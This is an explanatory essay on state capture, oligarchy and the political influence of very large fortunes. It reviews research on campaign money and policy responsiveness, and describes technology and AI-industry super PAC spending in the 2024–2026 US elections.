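# Concentrated Wealth, State Capture and the Risks of Private Government in the Age of AI

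## What does it mean for private wealth to capture a state?

State capture occurs when private actors shape a country's laws and rules to their own advantage. The term came out of research around 2000 on the former Soviet bloc, where a few businesspeople had grown very rich while the new states were still writing their laws. Scholars have since applied it much more widely. Rift Valley Institute's *State Capture in Africa* (2026) lists South Africa under President Jacob Zuma alongside current debates about oligarchic influence in the United States.

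State capture raises an old question about whether a person can be so rich that no government can hold them to its laws. The question now is whether the owner of a very large fortune can control a state, escape it, or replace it with a private government, and whether advanced AI, which private companies are building, makes any of those easier.

Many people see large fortunes as a threat to self-government because voters cannot remove their owners. Others see them as a check on the state, because a government can do more or less as it likes when nobody has the independent wealth to oppose it. Both groups make claims about what money can buy, which evidence can help test.

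### How large the fortunes are

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, was worth about $890 billion on 1 December 2026, according to the Forbes ranking in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Jeff Bezos of Amazon came second with $377 billion and Larry Page of Google third with $244 billion. The top ten, all US citizens, together held $2.8 trillion. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires with a combined $19.7 trillion, up from $15.8 trillion a year earlier and $8.9 trillion in 2017.

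Counts of billionaires rise with inflation and ordinary growth, so shares of world wealth are a better guide to concentration. World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* puts the share of the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, at just over 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995. This group now owns three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. Its members average almost €1 billion each, against about €6,500 for a person in the bottom half, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The group's share has grown by about two percentage points in thirty years, which is slower than headlines about single fortunes suggest.

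AI is one reason for the recent jump. ABC News' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026) credits many of the year's gains to big AI investments and new share listings such as SpaceX's. UBS identified 440 billionaires who back highly uncertain "moonshot" ventures. They hold $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of that wealth.

Musk's fortune of $890 billion would fund the US federal government, which spends a little over $7 trillion a year, for about six weeks. It would cover British public spending for around six months and Kenya's national budget for more than twenty years.

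These comparisons are popular and mostly misleading. A budget is a flow, which a government spends and mostly collects again the next year, while net worth is a stock, which an owner can spend only once. Musk could not really spend his even once, because most of it consists of shares, and selling them in bulk would lower their price and give somebody else control of the companies. His net worth is also much less stable than the revenue of a large state, which does not fall by half in seven weeks. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, reports that Musk's fortune fell from $1.32 trillion in mid-June, just after SpaceX listed its shares, to $683.6 billion at the start of August, then rose to $1.04 trillion in October.

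A year's growth in wealth is a fairer comparison with an annual budget. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the largest fortunes have grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s. At that rate, $890 billion would grow by about $70 billion in a year, roughly twice Kenya's budget and 1% of the US federal budget.

But someone who wants political power only needs to influence the people who make the decisions, and that costs far less than matching a government's budget, most of which goes on things like pensions, health care and interest. All the candidates, parties and outside groups in the 2024 US federal elections together spent about $16 billion, under 2% of Musk's current fortune. An owner can also borrow against shares without selling them. So the point about stocks and flows is right, but it does little to show that a fortune of this size is politically harmless.

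### Bribery, lobbying and capture

*Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, was the first to define state capture exactly, as firms shaping the rules of the game through private payments to public officials and politicians. The paper distinguishes state capture from administrative corruption, in which firms pay officials to change how they apply existing rules, and from influence, in which firms shape the rules without paying anyone.

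A bribe of any size is administrative corruption, rather than state capture, if it leaves the law unchanged. In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann explained to a South African judicial inquiry that a driver who slips a police officer a small sum to avoid a traffic fine commits administrative corruption, and so does a large firm that pays a politician a fortune for an exemption.

Ordinary lobbying falls under what the 2000 paper called influence. A solar industry association might send legislators a study of the jobs a tariff would eliminate, ask for a meeting and testify at a public hearing where the steelworkers' union testifies too. It wants to change the rule, but it tries to do so with arguments and information that its opponents can answer.

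Regulatory capture, in which a single agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate, is narrower than state capture. The economist George Stigler, who set out the theory in 1971, pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that licensed airlines. Since its creation in 1938, the board had not let one new carrier into the market for major routes. The existing airlines benefited, but they had not taken over Congress, the courts or the tax system.

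South Africa provides an example of state capture. Mcebisi Jonas testified that in 2015, when he was deputy finance minister, a member of the Gupta business family offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand in return for cooperating with the family's interests. A finance minister has a large part in writing the rules on public money, as well as applying them.

The 2000 definition depends on illicit payments. This is a serious limitation for rich democracies, because much of what worries people about American or British politics is legal. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, argues that capture often takes legal forms, because captors may have shaped the relevant laws. Rules on lobbying and campaign finance are the obvious candidates. This seems right, and the broader sense of the term, which covers both legal and illegal means, is more useful. But the original definition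 used payment to distinguish capture from influence, and without that test any successful lobbying campaign starts to look like capture. Dávid-Barrett (2023) uses control as the test instead, so that capture occurs when narrow groups take over the institutions and processes that make policy and turn them away from the public interest. That helps, although people disagree about what the public interest is.

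Early work on state capture treated private firms as the captors. Ismail (2025) describes a current understanding closer to collusion, usually between a country's executive and a small circle of wealthy businesspeople, and Kaufmann notes that many political scientists now count politicians and parties as captors too. When a president hands out fortunes to friends, the wealth comes from political power, so such cases provide little evidence about whether wealth can produce that power.

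### How wealth gives power without a bribe

Three older ideas explain how owners can get their way when nobody breaks a law.

The first is oligarchy. Aristotle used the word for rule by the rich, and thought their wealth mattered more to the definition than their number. Building on this, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues in *Oligarchy* (2011) that very rich people mainly need politics to defend their wealth against theft, confiscation, taxes and other claims on their income. Oligarchy, in this sense, is a political order in which a few very rich people can reliably defend their wealth and interests through politics. They need not hold office, and elections can still be free. In a country like the United States, the courts and police already protect property, so Winters expects the rich to concentrate on limiting their taxes, with the help of an industry of lawyers, accountants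 and lobbyists.

Oligarchs need not agree with each other to capture a state. Kaufmann writes that a closed group of noble families monopolised government in the Greek region of Attica until Solon's reforms, around 600 BC, opened offices to any citizen with enough land. Kaufmann calls the result "competitive capture". Today's billionaires could similarly compete over many questions while disagreeing less about how billionaires should be taxed.

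In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, described a kind of power that requires no political activity. Market economies leave decisions about investment and jobs to private owners. Governments cannot simply order a company to build a factory, yet voters punish them when factories close. Officials therefore try to keep owners content even before anyone lobbies them. Structural power is the influence owners have because a government needs their investment and taxes. It is strongest when owners have somewhere better to invest, but it has limits. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Congress passed a series of environmental and consumer laws that much of American business opposed, and most investors stayed.

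The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to a failing firm, organisation or state: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and pressing for change. Hirschman argued that the threat of exit can make officials listen, but actual exit can weaken voice, because the people with the most means and the strongest demands often leave first, and those who remain have less leverage. When wealthy parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose some of their most effective critics. Very rich people are unusual in having plenty of both exit and voice, since they can fund a campaign against a tax while preparing to move if they lose.

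### The routes open to an owner

An owner who wants power over a government, or freedom from it, can buy influence inside the state, leave the state, or govern in its place.

Buying influence covers bribery, lobbying and campaign money. In the United States, campaign money often passes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. A billionaire can also gain from a contingent threat without spending anything, as when a senator drops a bill because the billionaire could fund an opponent at the next election.

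Leaving usually means jurisdictional arbitrage, which is choosing where to live, hold citizenship, incorporate or operate to fall under more favourable law. Some countries run citizenship-by-investment programmes, which legally grant nationality in return for a payment or investment. An owner can live in one country, hold a passport from another, and keep a company and assets elsewhere, so a person can escape one country's taxes while remaining subject to its criminal law.

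When private actors govern in place of a state, they often start with a special jurisdiction, an area inside a country where separate rules replace some national laws. A private operator sometimes writes those rules. A community is a privately governed polity if owners or investors, rather than the residents' representatives, make and enforce its rules. The main worry is unaccountable power, which means that the people subject to it cannot remove or overrule whoever holds it, or make them answer for what they do. Dictatorships have the same defect, so private rule should be compared with actual states, not only with well-run democracies.

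In practice the routes overlap. A believable threat to leave gives an owner more bargaining power in a tax debate, and creating a special jurisdiction takes influence because a national legislature generally has to authorise it.

AI affects all of them through a small number of firms. Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, do research and carry out long tasks across many fields. These companies depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run the models. A model uses compute whenever it works, so whoever controls more compute can run more AI workers at once. Compute is expensive, which favours those who already have capital. Data centres also stand on a country's soil and draw on its electricity grid, which gives governments a hold over AI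 companies that they lack over assets such as bank balances. Musk's fortune already depends partly on this business. Burleigh reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts cited future AI products and cloud-computing contracts among their reasons for calling SpaceX shares cheap.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a billionaire wants a law, gives money to several legislators, and the legislature passes the law. This shows less than it seems to. The legislators may have favoured the law all along, which would explain why the billionaire chose to fund them. Most voters may have wanted it too. Or the billionaire may have had a good argument. A convincing case for capture would need to establish four things:

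1. **Benefit.** Officials changed a rule, or blocked a change, in a way that favours identifiable owners.
2. **Channel.** The owners had some means of pressure or reward, such as a payment, a job offer, campaign money or a threat to move investment, and the officials knew of it before they decided.
3. **Causation.** Without the wealth, the decision would probably have gone the other way. The best evidence comes from issues on which the owners and the majority wanted opposite things, or from comparisons between similar officials who did and did not face the money.
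4. **Persistence.** The owners win repeatedly on what matters most to them, and their opponents cannot undo the result through elections or the courts.

A benefit and a channel of influence on their own show only attempted influence. With evidence of causation, they show successful influence, which is common in every democracy. Successful influence should probably count as capture only if it persists. By this standard, the offer that Jonas described and refused is strong evidence of a channel but no evidence of success. The case that the Guptas captured part of the South African state has to rest on other decisions.

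Causation is the hardest of the four to establish. The research behind the 2000 paper relied on a survey that asked company managers whether private payments to parliament, courts, parties and other institutions had affected their business. Managers are well placed to notice such payments, but they can't easily tell whether a law would have passed without them.

The test can also miss real power. Structural power and contingent threats may leave no payment, meeting or bill to study, so a lack of such evidence does not prove that owners are weak. Taken too far, however, this reasoning makes capture impossible to disprove, because any defeat for the rich can be dismissed as something they never really cared about. Some outcomes have to count as evidence against capture, and the clearest would be the passage of a costly law that very rich people fought hard and openly and then failed to repeal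 or escape.

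## Does political money change who wins office and what becomes law?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out how little money there is in American politics, given the stakes. Congress decides how to raise and spend trillions of dollars, and a single clause in a tax bill can be worth billions to one industry. About $16 billion went into the 2024 federal elections, roughly 0.2% of what the federal government spends in a year. If donations reliably bought laws, they would be among the best investments available, and we would expect companies and rich people to donate far more.

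Wealthy donors often give much less than the law allows. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder estimated in 2003 that the average top manager at a blue-chip US corporation gave about $7,500 to candidates, parties and committees in the 1997–1998 election cycle, when the limit was $25,000.

### Why is there so little money?

Ansolabehere and his co-authors argued that political donations are mostly a kind of consumption. People give because they like taking part in politics, much as others buy season tickets. Competition between politicians keeps any one donor from getting much in return, which in their view explains why there is so little money in politics.

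In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) offer a more worrying explanation: interest groups rely on threats to fund a legislator's opponent unless the legislator cooperates. When such a threat works, the group doesn't fund the opponent, so there is no donation to report.

An example with invented numbers shows how cheap this can be. Two candidates each have a 50% chance of winning. A rich group wants them to back a bill that both dislike. Each would give up 4 percentage points of their chance of winning to avoid backing it. The group announces that if only one candidate backs the bill, it will spend enough to raise that candidate's chance to 60%, leaving the other at 40%. If both or neither back it, the group will spend nothing.

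If the rival refuses, backing the bill is worth 60 minus 4, or 56, compared with 50 for refusing. If the rival backs the bill, backing it too is worth 50 minus 4, or 46, compared with 40 for refusing. Each candidate therefore backs the bill whatever the other does, and the group wins their support without paying either of them. Both candidates would be better off if both refused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Chamon and Kaplan derived this result for sufficiently close races in a 2004 draft. Their theory also predicts that an interest group will give to only one side of a race, and that groups with narrow aims will mainly fund candidates who would win easily anyway.

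A third explanation is that much of what donors do for politicians never appears in the records of donations to candidates (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, 2024, revised April 2026). A donor can introduce a candidate to rich friends, organise a fundraiser, or pay for advertising through a non-profit group that does not have to name its funders. Such non-profits accounted for about a third of the political advertising by outside groups between 2008 and 2018.

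Researchers can test these explanations by looking at what happens to politicians who lose a big donor. If giving is mostly consumption, very little should change. If the donor relied on threats, the politician might even be better off. The politician should be worse off only if the donor was providing something valuable.

### Whose preferences become law?

The best-known evidence on money and policy compares government decisions with the preferences of different income groups, rather than with donations. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, representing the poor, the middle and the affluent. He then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

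Proposals were more likely to be adopted when they had more support from any of the three groups. But the affluent and the middle mostly wanted the same things (their support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match), so a government that followed only one of them would appear to follow both. Gilens tried to separate the groups' influence by keeping only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these, support among the affluent still predicted adoption, while support among the poor or the middle had almost no relationship with it.

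Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, instead used all the proposals, added the positions of major interest groups, and estimated the influence of the affluent, average citizens and interest groups simultaneously. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03, practically zero, for average citizens. They concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Many journalists reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

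In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to see who got their way when the affluent and the middle disagreed. Majorities of the two groups were on the same side of 1,594 proposals, or almost 90%. On the other 185, they won about equally often, the affluent 98 times and the middle 87.

The affluent were better than the middle at getting proposals passed. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. In 67 of the middle's 87 wins, a proposal that the affluent wanted failed. Some of the affluent's wins moved policy to the left. Among the proposals that passed over the middle's objections, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

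Win rates alone do not establish who has influence, though. *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens 2015) distinguishes having influence over policy from getting the policies one wants. People without influence can still get the policies they want if they happen to agree with those who have it. The 90% agreement is therefore no evidence that politicians listen to the middle. The distinction does less to explain the 185 disputes, because a group that controlled policy would have won far more than 53% of them. At most, the affluent were the only income group with influence and did not have very much of it, which would fit with the Gilens and Page model explaining only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

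Another early objection was that regression cannot reliably separate the influence of two groups with such similar opinions. A critic tested this on simulated data and found that, even if the middle had more than half as much influence as the affluent, the method would estimate its influence as near zero about a fifth of the time. Gilens reran the simulation and found that the critic had mistakenly discarded about 95% of the simulated datasets, keeping only those in which middle-income opinion had an unusually weak connection with policy. When he removed that filter and corrected a second error, the figure fell below 1%. Similar opinions make the estimates less precise, but they do not bias them towards the affluent.

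### Simpson's paradox

The decision to keep only proposals with a gap between the groups is a more serious problem. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

The table below shows 400 hypothetical proposals, 100 in each row. The poor and the affluent differ by 20 points on every one, so all 400 would pass Gilens's filter.

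| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that became law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The share of proposals that became law increased with support among the poor. It rose from 40% to 50% among proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did, and from 30% to 40% among those that the poor liked more.

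When we combine them, the share of proposals that become law is 40% whether support among the poor is 30%, 50% or 70%. At 50% support, for example, 80 of 200 proposals become law. An analyst would see no relationship and conclude that politicians ignore the poor. The same analyst would find that the affluent matter a lot, because the share that become law rises from 30% to 40% to 50% as affluent support grows. This happens because the proposals that the affluent like more are more likely to become law to begin with, and they also tend to have less support among the poor, so the two patterns cancel out.

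Enns shows that this head start could account for Gilens's result. He created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence and analysed them using Gilens's method. The typical estimate of influence was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. When he allowed for the head start in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

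Enns warns against concluding from these results that the two groups have equal influence. The numbers in the table would be the same if a government gave both groups equal weight plus a 10-point advantage to whatever the affluent liked more, or if it ignored the poor completely and simply passed more of what the affluent supported. Enns ran into the same problem in his simulations, where his corrected method estimated the poor's influence at 0.31 even when he gave influence only to the affluent. The two groups' preferences are too similar for anyone to tell from these data which group politicians are listening to.

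In a blog exchange with Enns titled *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) suggested that the head start sounds close to what people had taken from Gilens all along. Enns replied that it may not be an advantage, because it also applies to proposals that most affluent people oppose. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It would be strange to say that the affluent gained from a better chance of a cut that about 83% of them did not want.

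In Gilens's data, when two proposals had the same support among the affluent, the one that the poor liked more was less likely to pass. A government that merely followed the affluent would have been equally likely to pass either, so something else was probably working against the proposals the poor preferred. Enns's possible explanations include organised interests, politicians' own views, and billionaires or the largest corporations.

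The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence has lost its main support. When Enns treated the public as a single group, public support for a proposal predicted its adoption at least as well as business groups' positions did. He also cites a California study by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington, who compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that lower-income residents got less representation.

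### The billionaires missing from the data

Neither side of this dispute has measured the influence of very rich people. By Enns's figures, a household at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,400 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. Their data could show this only if the affluent had roughly the same opinions as the very rich.

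The people Gilens called affluent probably have more in common with middle-income people than with multimillionaires. Enns used a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, and compared their answers to 66 policy questions with those of the general public. The correlation was 0.67. The affluent and middle-income people have a correlation of 0.94, and middle-income people are almost indistinguishable from the general public, so the correlation between the affluent and the wealthy Chicagoans can be at most about 0.88. This estimate is rough because the two correlations come from different questions in different years. Also, $7.5 million is tiny next to the largest fortunes, and there is no comparable survey of people with $100 billion, partly because there are so few of them.

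The data also leave out anything that never became a public proposal. Polling companies ask about ideas already under discussion, so if a few donors persuaded party leaders to drop a wealth tax before the public heard of it, the proposal would not be among the 1,779 in the data. The Gilens data therefore neither support nor undermine the claim that billionaires run American politics.

### What happens when a donor dies

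Well-funded candidates usually win, but this proves little about the effect of money, because donors favour likely winners, such as incumbents and candidates in friendly districts. Research that corrects for this tends to find modest effects. Steven Levitt (1994) compared repeated contests between the same candidates and found that recorded campaign spending had only a small effect on results. Advertising also has a small effect. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018) found that about 22 extra advertisements per voter in a candidate's favour raised the candidate's vote share by around half a percentage point.

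Battaglini and colleagues got around this problem by studying what happened to candidates when major donors died. They identified the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle by total reported political giving, then searched more than 1,000 online sources for biographical details, including dates of death. Over the six House election cycles from 2008 to 2018, 278 of these donors died, and 887 candidates lost at least one supporter as a result. The researchers compared each candidate's results in cycles with and without such a loss, adjusting for factors such as the district's support for the candidate's party.

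A donor's death has little to do with how a campaign is going, which makes it close to a natural experiment. Candidates who were about to lose a donor looked much like other candidates. The effect of a death was also similar for the oldest donors and younger ones, so candidates do not seem to have prepared for deaths they could have expected.

Losing a top donor reduced a candidate's chance of election by about 2.8 percentage points. The effect was about ten times larger in tight races than in others. The loss lowered the candidate's vote share by only 0.3 points on average, but by 1.2 points in competitive races, which is enough to decide some of them.

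The loss of the donor's own cheques does not explain this, because direct gifts from the donor who died fell by only about $380 on average from one cycle to the next, and candidates who had received more from that donor did not suffer more. Other changes were larger. The share of money coming from other top donors fell by 1.1 percentage points, and outside groups spent about $8,700 less on advertising for the candidate. Sitting members of Congress attended about 20% fewer social events on trips paid for by private organisations and interest groups. Only about one in five candidates found a replacement top donor within a year.

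Deaths of top donors who lived in the candidate's state but had never given to that candidate had no clear effect. So the relationship itself seems to matter, and the donation is mostly a sign that it exists. This fits the idea of hidden support better than the idea that giving is only consumption, although the researchers do not claim to have ruled out consumption or threats. Some donors could give for pleasure while others expect something back.

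### From winning office to writing laws

The same study also provides weaker evidence on what legislators do in office. About half of the legislators concerned sponsored at least one bill relevant to the donor's company in the last cycle before the donor's death. Of those who did, about three quarters sponsored no such bill after the death.

There are good reasons to discount the 75% figure. A bill counted as "relevant" if it fell into the same broad policy area as the company's business, and the classification has only 20 areas, such as health, defence and agriculture. A legislator who sponsors a farm bill in one Congress may turn to other topics in the next for many reasons. Battaglini and colleagues do not report how many legislators whose donors were still alive also dropped a topic, so nobody can say how much of the 75% is related to the death. The figure also covers only sponsorship,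 and many sponsored bills never become law.

The more careful estimates, which are probably a better guide, are much smaller. After losing a donor, legislators spread their bills over slightly fewer topics (by about 8% of a standard deviation) and voted slightly closer to their party's middle (by about 12%). This suggests that a typical top donor pulls a legislator a little away from the party and towards the donor's own concerns. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the comparison includes only politicians who won despite losing a donor, and they may have relied less on donors to begin with.

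Money may matter more for some kinds of law than for others. Thomas Stratmann's 2002 work on repeated votes in Congress found that contributions could have a large effect on financial legislation. Money probably has the most influence on this sort of subject, because the details are worth a great deal to banks and few voters follow them. Gilens's surveys would mostly miss this influence, because pollsters rarely ask the public about technical banking rules.

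There is better evidence that donors get access to policymakers. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran a field experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The researchers randomly varied whether each office learned that the prospective attendees had made political donations. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when their office knew about the donations. Because the disclosure was random, differences between the offices or the attendees cannot easily explain the result.

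The experiment tested whether donors got meetings, not whether those meetings changed anyone's mind or vote. But access is valuable even if no legislator trades a vote for a donation. A legislator who hears mostly from donors will know their problems in detail, and may come to see those problems as the important ones without noticing any pressure.

### What can one very large fortune do?

Extending these findings to someone with hundreds of billions of dollars is risky. The donors in the death study were the most generous in the country, but their average giving ranged from only about $60,000 to $380,000 per cycle. The largest single donor in a cycle gave between $3 million and $72 million. About a fifth of the donors who died had appeared on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, or shared a surname with someone who had. There was no statistically clear evidence that losing one of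 them hurt candidates more than losing another top donor. By contrast, losing a donor in the top quarter by total political giving hurt almost four times as much as losing one of the rest. This suggests that a fortune gives its owner little influence over elections until the owner uses it in politics.

One cannot simply multiply the 2.8 points to estimate the effect of a huge budget, either, because that figure is for losing an established supporter, along with their friends and introductions, and a newcomer may have none of those. Most House races are not close enough for extra money to change the winner, and rivals can also find rich backers of their own. The estimated effect of losing a donor was somewhat smaller after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision opened the way to unlimited outside spending, perhaps because donors had become easier to replace. But the difference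 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of a fortune should matter most for contingent threats, because the same money can threaten many people at once. Suppose a fortune's owner credibly threatened to spend $10 million against any House member who opposed a certain bill. Carrying out the threat against all 435 members would cost $4.35 billion, or about half a percent of Elon Musk's fortune at the start of December 2026. If the threat worked, it would cost almost nothing, because little of the money would be spent. An ordinary industry association could not make such a threat credible.

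The threat might not work so smoothly. Legislators in safe seats might ignore it, another billionaire could offer to protect those who resisted, and voters might punish anyone who seemed to be taking orders. The donor-death study does not test this, because its finding about donors who had never given to a candidate concerns the candidate's chance of winning, and a successful threat can change a legislator's vote without affecting the election. A better test would be whether legislators vote differently after the death of a rich person who could have funded their opponents. Until someone runs that test, the most direct evidence on very large fortunes will come from races in which their owners have openly spent money, as several technology billionaires did between 2024 and 2026.

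## What did technology fortunes buy in American politics between 2024 and 2026?

Three hundred billionaires and their immediate families gave more than $3 billion to the 2024 federal elections, or 19% of all contributions, according to a New York Times analysis reported by Political Wire (2026). Before the Supreme Court relaxed campaign finance rules in 2010, the billionaire share was 0.3%. Washington Post reporter Beth Reinhard told Desjardins and Jackson of PBS that spending by the 100 richest Americans rose from $46 million in 2004 to over $1 billion in 2024. About 80% of the 2024 money went to Republicans, largely because technology billionaires had moved to the right.

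Elon Musk gave about $290 million in 2024 to help elect Donald Trump. He gave $486 million in the 2026 cycle to help Republicans in the midterms, according to Bloomberg figures that include filings released in December, cited in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). The widely reported figure of $445 million covers donations only up to 14 October. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) reports that CNBC put the total at $515 million and that Musk's super PAC later refunded $20 million of his money. Some counts are higher because they add state filings to federal ones, as the New York Times did for its pre-election total of $474 million, cited in *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

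Even $486 million is only about 0.055% of Musk's fortune. Someone with $200,000 who gave the same share would have given about $110.

Musk was the largest of a very small group of donors. By mid-October, 20 people had put over $2 billion into federal races, and 100 people had supplied 64% of the money spent by outside groups such as super PACs, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). The final shares may differ because a lot of money arrived late. Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent $171 million of its $471 million for the year between 15 October and 23 November, and had $3.5 million left at the end of that period, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

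### What the AI super PACs wanted

Musk backed Republicans in general, whereas the AI super PACs focused mostly on who would write the rules for AI. States had begun to pass AI laws, but Congress had not. Many AI companies argued that fifty sets of rules would slow them down and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They wanted pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

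Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favours light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

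Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of it went towards elections. That condition may have little effect if the gift frees up other money for elections. Public First argues for tighter rules on the industry that funds it, but Anthropic still has a commercial interest in which rules pass.

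AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to such groups before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). They were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund in 2024 and spent it opposing candidates who favoured strict crypto rules and helping friendly candidates in both parties. Such a fund works partly as a threat to other politicians who might support strict rules, since they can see what happened to the candidates it attacked.

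### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He then ran for the congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who represents it.

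Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million for Bores. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

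Bores came second in a crowded race on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, is another state assembly member who also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent more lost, and Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without getting an opponent of AI regulation in his place.

It is hard to know whether Bores lost because of the attacks, since without them he would have had less national attention and probably much less than $15 million in outside support. Before the vote, he warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Afterwards, he told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

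### How to lose with a 92% win rate

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026. Musk had put more than $200 million into the Texas Senate race, where the Republican, Ken Paxton, lost to James Talarico. Trump had carried Texas by double digits two years earlier, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988 (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). Nationwide, 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost. He said he felt "pretty foolish" but that the results might have been much worse without his money.

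Extra advertising usually moves a race by a point or less, so it can easily help a candidate who still loses. Musk's side also faced plenty of opposing money. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent $345 million on the general election and its Democratic counterpart spent $282 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). Only 3% of the Republican group's money backed winners, compared with 100% of the Democratic group's. A national swing towards one party can produce a gap like this even if both groups spent equally well.

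The AI networks did badly in the few close races they entered. Together they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it went on primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in those contests was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

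Crypto's Fairshake did better on paper. A spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were, with a slightly different total:

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Backed the winner |
| --- | --- |
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 |
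| Both together | 84 of 92, or 91% |
| Share of its $154.5 million | About half |

A group can get a high win rate by making many small donations to candidates who would have won anyway, and one expensive defeat barely changes that rate. The crypto industry, for example, spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator from Ohio, from returning to the Senate, but he won. PaidForPolitics similarly found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, although only 44% of general-election outside money backed a winner.

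Supporting candidates who are certain to win makes more sense as a way to gain their goodwill than as a way to change who sits in Congress. Chamon and Kaplan's theory predicted that groups with narrow aims would do this. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the AI networks wanted "a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can often stop a bill.

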